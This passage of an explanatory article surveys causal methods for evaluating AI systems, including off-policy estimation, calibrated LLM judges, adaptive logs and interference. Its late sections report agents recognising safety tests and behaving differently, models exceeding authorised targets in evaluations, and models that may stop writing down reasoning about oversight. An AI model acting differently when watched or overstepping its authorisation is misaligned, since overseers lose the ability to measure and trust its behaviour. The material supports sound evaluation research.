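Although the log isn't needed for identification, it can make the predictions of r more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of making these predictions, using 48 difficult news articles, 20 summarising systems and a language model that rated the summaries. They created both the logs and the experiments by sampling from the stored ratings, with simulated users choosing the models.

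Each method recommended a system for each article. A method's regret is the average reward lost by following its recommendations instead of using the best system.

| Method | Use of the log | Average rank in 48 settings | Regret above the best method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Fits log and experiment together, and uses the experiment to decide how much the log counts | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | Fits the logged outcomes | 2.83 | 7.9% |
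| Experiment only | None | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Fits the log, then corrects it with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log, then corrects it with both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation | Learns from the log how to summarise the text, then fits the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

No method performed best in every setting, and the top methods performed similarly. Although the experiment-only method ignores the log, its regret with 20 experimental results was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in the runs with a large one. This difference is presumably due to chance, and it is as large as many of the differences between methods. With 200 experimental results and the simpler of two reward formulas, the experiment-only method did slightly better than every method that used the log.

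The best method also depends on the question. The representation method was the worst at recommending a system for each article, but it had the smallest error when the researchers compared four of the methods on estimating each system's average value. Its error was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.048 for CVCI.

The second test used real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with one stored patch from each coding agent for each problem. The representation method was among the best when the reward depended mostly on how small and focused a patch was. Methods that fitted the logged outcomes did better once the reward depended mostly on whether the patch worked. In 20 of 25 versions of the reward, the top two methods were less than 0.0015 apart. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that a company should still confirm any decision to deploy with a live randomised test.

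### Why a second message breaks the theorem

The fourth assumption fails as soon as the user can reply. Suppose demanding readers always ask for more detail when they get a short summary, and the model then writes a long one. Only easygoing readers end up with short summaries, and 90% of them are satisfied in the experiment. If everybody got a short summary and had to keep it, only 60% would be satisfied. Random assignment still makes the two models comparable, but no longer makes short summaries comparable with long ones.

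The replay fails too, because it stops after a single reply. A company could still compare whole sessions, as Agent Arena does, but would lose the extra precision. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore restrict their theorem to single exchanges and leave longer interactions to future work.

### Calibrating an automated judge

Evaluating even a single exchange requires rating the outputs. Careful ratings are expensive, so developers often use a cheap language model as a judge, but such judges tend to favour long answers. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose correcting the judge's scores with a small number of careful ratings.

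The first step is calibration. The analyst gets expensive labels for a random sample of the old model's replies and fits a function f that converts the judge's score into the expected label. The function can also take account of the reply's length. The new model then answers the same prompts, the judge scores its replies, and the average of f(S) estimates its value, where S is the judge's score. If some of those replies also have labels, the estimate becomes

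V = average of f(S) over all replies + average of (Y − f(S)) over the labelled replies.

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator.

The calibration may not hold for the new model. Suppose 70% of customers are satisfied with the old agent's replies that score 8 out of 10. A wordier agent's replies might also score 8 but satisfy only 55% of customers, so the estimate would be 15 points too high. Landesberg and Narayan therefore add an audit, in which the analyst collects 50 to 200 expensive labels for the new model's replies and tests whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero. If it isn't, the analyst must recalibrate or decline to report a value.

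The method was tested on 4,961 opening prompts from Arena's chatbot-ranking site. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B. The four alternatives were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a new system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels at about 16 times the cost. Because the labels came from a language model, the experiment measures how well one model's scores predict another's, not how well they predict human satisfaction.

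Using all the prompts, with labels for 5% of them, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of models correctly. Averaged over all sample sizes and shares of labels, it ranked 94% correctly. Uncalibrated scores already ranked 91% correctly, perhaps because four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful model. Calibration improved the estimated values much more than the rankings, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value from 0% to about 95%.

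Labelling all five models' replies with GPT-5 would have cost $55, about 14 times the $4.05 cost of the calibrated method. The $4.05 excludes audits. At the same prices, auditing the four other models with 200 labels each would add $1.76 and reduce the ratio to about nine.

Three models passed the audit, but the unhelpful one failed because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high. If labels are yes or no and 70% of replies succeed, an audit with 100 labels has only an even chance of detecting a smaller error of 9 percentage points. A company choosing between two agents a few points apart would need a much larger audit. In a separate test on code, Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4o mini's calibrated scores for its own programs were 0.065 too high, and they advise against letting a model judge itself without an audit.

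Calibration also requires the labelled sample to resemble the cases under evaluation. In a test where about half of the true answers were positive, calibrating on a sample with 30% positives made the estimate 0.14 too low. This mismatch barely affected an older correction that uses only the judge's false positive and false negative rates, but that correction was much less precise when the samples matched.

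### Importance weighting between language models

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the other models from the old model's replies alone. Weighted importance sampling put 38% of the pairs in the right order, worse than guessing. For the larger Llama model, the effective sample size was 0.7% of the log.

They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to 82%, but accuracy across all models reached only 47%. A high effective sample size is not reassuring here, because smoothing makes the weights more equal. If all the weights were equal, the effective sample size would be 100%, and every new model's estimate would be the old model's average.

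Landesberg and Narayan emphasise the lack of overlap between the old model's replies and the new model's. They defined a region of typical replies that contains 90% of what the new model writes, then measured what share of the old model's replies fall inside it. For the larger Llama model, the share was 19%. They recommend relying on logged replies only when the share is at least 70%, and only the copy with a different seed met that threshold.

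Even for that copy, the effective sample size before smoothing was 26% rather than 100%, although the two models were identical and every weight should have been exactly 1. The researchers had calculated the probabilities after the fact through a hosted service, and small discrepancies add up over a long reply. They could not separate the effect of these discrepancies from that of poor overlap. Recording the old model's probabilities as it writes would only partly solve the discrepancy problem, because the company must still calculate the new model's probabilities.

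### Extending a finished trial to an updated model

Some hospitals use programs that warn doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis. A trial can assign hospitals at random to use such a program or not, but developers keep updating their programs after the trial ends. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to use a finished trial to calculate a range for the results of a program that the trial did not include.

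A warning program always gives the same output for the same patient, so the trial has no data on alerts for patients whom none of its programs flagged. Doctors may also pay less attention to a program that raises many false alarms, so an identical alert can have different effects depending on which program sends it. Chen and Oberst deal with this through three assumptions:

- For the same output, a better-performing program never leads to a worse outcome.
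- When a program raises no alert, doctors act as if there were no program, so its performance makes no difference.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0% and 100% survival.

The calculation considers each kind of patient separately. If the new program raises no alert, results from similar patients without an alert apply directly. If it raises an alert, survival under a less accurate program that also raised one is a lower limit, and survival under a more accurate program that did so is an upper limit. If no program in the trial raised an alert for such patients, their survival rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

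Their simulation has four equal-sized groups of patients, whose risk of disease ranges from 90% in group 1 to 50% in group 4. An alert raises survival by about 15 percentage points in group 1, where doctors are already watchful, and by about 55 points in the other groups. The table shows results calculated from the simulation's probabilities, assuming unlimited data.

| Program | Groups with alerts | Accuracy | True survival | Range calculated from the trial |
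|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 30.0% | In the trial |
| First | 2 | 42.5% | 43.6% | In the trial |
| Second | 3 and 4 | 37.5% | 56.9% | In the trial |
| New program A | 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4–82.5% |
| New program B | 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1–62.5% |

The trial is enough to show that program A would beat both tested programs, because each of A's alerts matches one that doctors received in the trial. B is the most accurate program in the table, yet it saves far fewer patients than A because doctors already suspect what half of its alerts report. B's range is wide because nobody in group 1 got an alert during the trial.

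Chen and Oberst recommend including several programs in a trial, partly to test the assumptions. If two programs both raise alerts for some patients and the more accurate program has worse results among them, the first assumption is false. But this aim can conflict with that of covering many patients. The programs in the simulated trial flag different groups, so together they cover many patients but have no alerts in common on which to run the test.

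### Using whether an alert would have been correct

In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) narrow these ranges by also using the correct prediction for each person in the trial. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Their revised assumption about trust is that when a program has a better record with similar people, its correct predictions help more, but its wrong ones do more harm because people follow them.

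Suppose a new program raises alerts for a group of patients whom no earlier program flagged. A third of them have the disease. Without an alert, 40% of the patients with the disease and 85% of the others survived. The alert is correct for patients with the disease, so their survival rate with it would be between 40% and 100%. It is wrong for the others, so their survival rate would be between 0% and 85%. The group's overall survival rate would then be between 13% and 90%, which is narrower than 0% to 100% but still wide.

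The team tested the method on simulated bail decisions, using data on 1,891 real defendants. A program alerts the judge if a defendant's risk score, from 1 to 6, is above a threshold. The outcome is scored from 0 to 1, with a higher score if the defendant appears in court and a small penalty if the judge requires bail. Two of the experiments used only data from before any program was in use.

| Threshold for an alert | Defendants flagged | True value | Range | Width | Width with Chen and Oberst's method |
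|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 3 | 28.1% | 0.696 | 0.624–0.764 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Score above 1 | 80.2% | 0.695 | 0.349–0.803 | 0.454 | 0.802 |

The two programs are almost equally good, but the range for the second is more than three times as wide because that program flags more defendants (last column). All the alerts are new, so under the older method the width equals the share of defendants flagged. Knowing which alerts are correct removes roughly half of that uncertainty, but each additional alert still adds some.

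With data only from before deployment, these ranges can't show that a program does harm, and they can show that it does no harm only if every alert is correct. This is because the result without alerts is the lower limit for each correct alert and the upper limit for each wrong one, so the value of current practice always lies within the range. Data from a program that did raise alerts can narrow the ranges. In an experiment that included a program with a threshold of 3, the width of the range for a program with a threshold of 1 fell to 0.331.

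The method requires the correct prediction to be known for everyone, and making a prediction must not change which one is correct. Both conditions are plausible for a diagnosis that doctors later confirm. In the bail example, the correct prediction depends on whether a defendant would miss court if released without bail, which nobody observes for those who had to post it. The simulation supplied these missing answers. When the researchers hid them, the range for the threshold of 3 widened from 0.140 to 0.204 but still contained the true value.

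### What each design takes on trust

Auditing a calibrated judge is the most direct check in these designs because it uses the new model's own replies. It relies on the expensive label measuring what the company cares about. The company can collect the label before launch if it is an expert's opinion, but if the label is whether the customer's problem was solved, real customers have to use the new model first, which makes the audit a small trial.

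Jin and Syrgkanis's approach could avoid exposing anyone to a new model, but it assumes that people would react to the model's outputs as they did to similar outputs in the experiment. When the new outputs are unlike those in the experiment, the fitted scores still give an estimate that looks precise. Chen and Oberst's method gives a wider range in that case, which shows that evidence is lacking. However, it relies on assumptions about how much people trust a program, which a trial can only partly test.

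That caution makes the method hard to apply to free text, because almost every reply from a new chatbot would count as an output the trial never tested. The analyst could sort replies into a few kinds, such as "offers a refund" and "refuses", but would have to assume that nothing else about the wording affects the customer. The method is easier to apply to an AI system with only a few possible outputs, such as a monitor that decides whether to flag an agent's tool call for human review.

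## When agents, users and logging systems adapt

Most of the methods discussed so far treat the log as a sample from a world that stays the same. Real systems adapt in at least four ways, and each violates a different assumption.

| What adapts | Assumption that fails | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The logging system learns from outcomes as it runs | The records are independent of each other | Reweighting |
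| Users, competitors or attackers respond to the new policy | People will respond to an action as they did in the log | Repeated re-estimation, staged release |
| People and AI agents influence one another | One case's treatment does not affect another's outcome | Randomising whole groups |
| The agent recognises a test | The agent acts in deployment as it did in the test | Realistic test contexts |

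In a broad sense, the last three are all failures of consistency, but they need different remedies.

### Logs from a system that learns as it runs

Many companies choose between options with a bandit algorithm, which sends more customers to whichever option is doing best. The algorithm's choices depend only on recorded data and chance, so sequential exchangeability holds. But the probability of assigning a customer to each option depends on earlier customers' outcomes, so the records are not independent.

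*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect with a trial that assigns two options equally at first and then gives the leader 90% of the cases. Suppose the shop does this with two opening messages, A and B, that each solve 50% of problems. It sends each message to 100 customers, then sends the leader to 180 of the next 200. In the first stage, B solves exactly 50 problems, while A is equally likely to solve 60 or 40 by luck. After that, both solve exactly half.

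| A's early luck | First stage | Second stage | Plain average | Importance weighting | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 of 100 | 90 of 180 | 53.6% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Bad | 40 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 41.7% | 45.0% | 43.1% |
| Average of the two | | | 47.6% | 50.0% | 48.7% |

The plain average of an option's results is too low because an adaptive system collects more data on options that do well early. The extra data corrects averages that started too high by chance, but those that started too low get little further data and stay low. Importance weighting removes this bias if it uses the probabilities with which the system was choosing options at the time.

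Ordinary confidence intervals are still not valid. Each second-stage customer who gets A has a weight of 1.1 after good luck and 10 after bad luck. Bad luck also makes the standard error of the second-stage part of the estimate about four times as large. Over many repetitions of the trial, the estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. The usual 95% interval assumes a single bell curve, so it is not valid in this kind of trial, however many customers take part.

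Hadad and colleagues solve this by giving each case a second weight. Let D_t be the doubly robust score for case t, and e_t the probability with which the algorithm chose the option under study. The estimate is

V = Σ h_t D_t / Σ h_t, where h_t = √e_t.

The variance of D_t is roughly proportional to 1/e_t, so the variance of h_t × D_t is about the same for every case. The total variance therefore no longer depends on whether the option happened to do well early on, and the estimate again follows a bell curve in large samples. Weighting by h_t introduces a small bias, shown in the last column of the table, which disappears as the data grow.

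The proof requires e_t to fall more slowly than 1/t. The most efficient bandit algorithms abandon poor options faster than that, so a company that wants valid confidence intervals later must keep trying those options a little more often. Reweighting cannot help if the algorithm tries an option only a handful of times and never tries it again.

In simulations with three options and 100,000 cases, ordinary intervals around the plain average contained the true value far too rarely when the options were similar or equal. The reweighted intervals contained it about as often as they should, even when the worst option had only about 50 cases. The plain average was often closer to the true value than the reweighted estimate, so its main problem was the intervals around it. Hadad and colleagues also recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid no matter when the analyst stops.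 They don't require logging probabilities, but they are often wider.

Later work covers algorithms that also take each customer's situation into account. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) gives the first estimator of a policy's value with a bell-curve guarantee for such data, provided the algorithm never stops exploring completely. Lee and Ma (2024), in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, provide a guarantee for a finite log of n cases:

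mean squared error ≤ (1/n) × (v² + average of E[w_i² × (m̂_i − m)²]).

Here v² is the variance that would remain with a perfect outcome model, w_i is the importance weight for case i, and m̂_i − m is the outcome model's error. Because the weights are squared, errors matter most for actions the algorithm has almost stopped choosing. Lee and Ma also point out that the usual way of splitting data to fit the outcome model assumes that records are independent. In an adaptive log, the analyst should instead predict each case with a model fitted only to earlier cases.

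These results all assume that the customers themselves do not change.

### When people respond to the new policy

The shop's new rule escalates only frustrated customers. Once people learn that complaining gets them a human, some calm customers may pretend to be frustrated. If 20% of all customers do so, the agent escalates 50% of customers instead of 30%. The share of problems solved hardly changes, at 81.4%, but the shop needs two-thirds more staff time than predicted from the log. The g-formula took the share of frustrated customers from the log, and the new rule changed that share.

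In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, D(θ) is the data distribution under an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ.

One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Their coin-flipping model can supply numbers for it. Suppose 70% of a risky group would default if the bank predicted 50% for everyone, and

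actual default rate = 70% + 0.2 × (predicted rate − 50%).

| Model | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 70% | 74% |
| Retrained once | 74% | 74.8% |
| Retrained twice | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

The first model fit the old data exactly, but its predictions were wrong as soon as the bank used them. Each retraining cuts the remaining error to a fifth of its previous size, until the model's predictions match the outcomes they produce. Perdomo and colleagues call this match performative stability.

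An unstable model can score better than a stable one, even by the bank's own measure. If the bank predicts a default rate of 83.3%, the actual rate is 76.7%. This prediction is further from the actual rate than the stable model's, but the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because individual outcomes are easier to predict when more people default. A bank that minimised its prediction error would therefore push more people into default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also raises the question of whether predictors that shape events and still look accurate are valuable. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring the outcome that matters, such as defaults or problems solved.

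Retraining converges only if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and how weakly depends on the shape of the error measure. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where it never settles. The same could happen to a shop if fraudsters use its chat channel when its model predicts little fraud there and leave when it predicts a lot. A model trained on a month with fraud predicts fraud, so the fraudsters leave. The next model, trained on a month without fraud, predicts none, and they come back. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can also converge to the worst possible model.

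Repeated re-estimation gives an up-to-date value for the current policy once people have had time to react to it, but it doesn't predict how they will react to the next policy. Changing the policy in small steps helps, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes versions of retraining that prevent large changes.

### Interventions that others can see

The effect of a change can depend on whether other decision-makers know about it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls an intervention "post-policy" (or, more simply, hidden) if the others have already chosen their rules and cannot respond, and "pre-policy" (visible) if they learn of it before choosing.

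In their example, half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs a hard-working one 1 and a lazy one 2. The employer gains from hiring hard-working applicants and loses from hiring lazy ones, but its automated hiring system's only information about applicants is whether they have a degree. In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university and the system hires only graduates, so workers gain 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average after the cost of university.

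Suppose a lottery now sends a random half of the workers to university. If the employer does not know about the lottery, its hiring system still rejects everyone without a degree, and workers' average welfare is 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75, half what it was before the lottery. If the employer does know, a degree gives it no information about the worker, so it does best by hiring everybody. Average welfare then rises to 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

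An estimate from old logs describes the effect of a change that customers don't know about, because the customers in the logs were responding to the old policy, but customers can usually see a launch. Hammond and colleagues note that with a single decision-maker, changing the probabilities of an action is essentially equivalent to changing the rule that produces them. With several decision-makers, the two can differ because the others may respond to the rule. To fully specify a soft intervention on an AI agent, the analyst therefore has to say who knows about it.

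*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cases where each party sees only some of the changes. For example, regular customers may notice before competitors do that the shop's agent has become more generous.

### When one case affects another

Even a randomised comparison can be misleading if the cases affect each other. Suppose 100 customers want an item and the shop has 50 in stock. A new agent places orders faster than the old one. In a trial that gives each agent half of the customers, all 50 of the new agent's customers get the item and none of the others do. The new agent seems to raise the success rate by 100 percentage points. But if it served everyone, 50% of customers would get the item, the same as with the old agent.

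The shop can avoid this by randomising whole groups. If it assigns agents by town, and each town has its own stock, both agents succeed 50% of the time. The estimate is less precise, though, because a trial in 20 towns has only 20 independent units, however many customers live there. If the shop has a single warehouse, it can switch all customers from one agent to the other on randomly chosen days, provided one day's orders do not affect the next day's stock.

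Gradually raising the new agent's share of customers can reveal the problem. The new agent succeeds every time when it handles up to half of the customers, but only 62.5% of the time when it handles 80% of them.

Another difficulty is that a platform may not know which of its users are people. In a March 2026 paper, *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati simulated a dating platform with 100 people and 100 bots posing as people. In each of 12 rounds, some users saw a "success story" about a happy couple in place of one of the four discussion threads in their feed. The outcome was how many of the four items a user liked or replied to. To find the true effects, they ran the whole platform once with everyone seeing the stories and once with nobody seeing them.

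| Quantity | Change in items liked or answered |
|---|---|
| True effect on humans | +0.505 |
| True effect on bots | −0.418 |
| True effect on all users | +0.043 |
| Five existing estimators | −0.028 to +0.022 |
| New method | +0.389 to +0.605 |

The stories increased activity among humans and reduced it among bots, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The new method first uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each account is human. It then forms groups of users that differ in their expected share of humans and in how often they saw the stories. Finally, it fits one equation to the groups' average activity over time and uses that equation to predict the activity of an all-human group with and without the stories.

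Cancellation does not explain every baseline's result. One baseline compared only accounts that were probably human and still gave −0.028, although the classifiers mislabelled at most about 8% of accounts. Perhaps people who had not seen a story changed along with those who had, because they were all reading the same threads, but the study does not distinguish this explanation from others. The new method was also less accurate with the best classifier than with the mid-ranked one, which the researchers attribute to reduced variety between the groups.

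The "humans" were played by the same language model as the bots and were told that success stories motivated them. The study is therefore evidence about estimators, not people. It does show that randomising whole groups would not be enough, because a trial on many separate platforms would correctly find an average effect near zero but miss the large effect on the "humans".

Companies could also simulate entire communities to compare policies before launch. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) calls the results "simulator-conditional", since they have the same limits as tests with simulated customers. In its invented example, 30% of discussions turn into harassment without an automated peacemaker and 8% do with one. If the peacemaker never provokes harassment, it would prevent 73% of the cases that occur without it (1 − 0.08/0.30). But some people may find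 it patronising and become more hostile, in which case 73% is only a lower bound and the overall drop in harassment hides the discussions it made worse.

### When the agent recognises a test

A safety test is supposed to be a hidden intervention. The developer changes the agent's surroundings, for example by planting a tempting password, and hopes that the agent acts as it would in deployment. If the agent recognises the test, it may behave differently, which would violate consistency.

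Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in 10% of real tasks. It recognises 40% of tests, at random, and never oversteps in those, so the measured rate is 6%. Running more tests would reduce the margin of error, but the rate would still be about 6%.

Even if the developer knew which runs the agent had recognised as tests, those runs would not be reliable evidence of its behaviour in real use. This is like having a log with missing actions. The 60% of runs that the agent did not recognise contribute 6 percentage points to the rate, and the other 40% could contribute anything from 0 to 40, so the true rate lies between 6% and 46%. An agent that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, if it takes risks because it treats the test as having no real consequences.

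This is a practical problem for current models. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a test of whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model aware of the evaluation could pass many such tests without being better aligned. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

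The critique does not show that evaluation awareness produced the perfect score. Astra may have improved, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

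Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test only partly solves the problem. OpenAI warns that as training continues, models may stop writing down their reasoning about oversight. The discarded runs may also contain the most dangerous situations, which would leave too few of them in the sample.

Realistic test contexts address the cause, because an agent given exactly the input it could get in real work must act with the same probabilities as it would there. Replayed conversations come close to this for single replies, but in a long task one implausible file or tool result can reveal that it is a test. An agent could also behave well until it saw something that no tester can produce in advance, such as news from after the launch.

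### What a staged release adds

A staged release gives a new agent to a few users first and expands if the results are good. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a preview for a small group of trusted partners, which the company held at the US government's request before general release. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

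The main advantage of a staged rollout is that the agent does real work, so an agent that believes it is being tested is mistaken. The outcomes also come from people who are using the new policy. Each stage limits the damage if the agent does badly.

Early users, such as trusted partners, can differ from the general public, though. A shop can avoid that problem by choosing the first customers at random. It should also compare results between stages, since a success rate that changes as the agent's share grows may be a sign of interference or of customers learning how the agent works.

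A small rollout stage can fail to reveal deliberate attacks. Suppose it would cost a fraudster 20,000 euros of effort to find a trick that makes the new agent issue false refunds, and the trick would earn 100,000 euros if the agent served every customer. While the agent serves only 10% of customers, the trick would earn 10,000 euros, so it is not worth finding. The shop could run that stage for months without seeing an attack, then face one soon after the full launch.

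A company can keep measuring a new agent's effect after launch by leaving a random 5% of customers with the old agent. Comparing the two groups separates the agent's effect from seasonal changes, which comparing this month with last month cannot do. But it misses effects that reach both groups, such as longer queues for the human staff they share.
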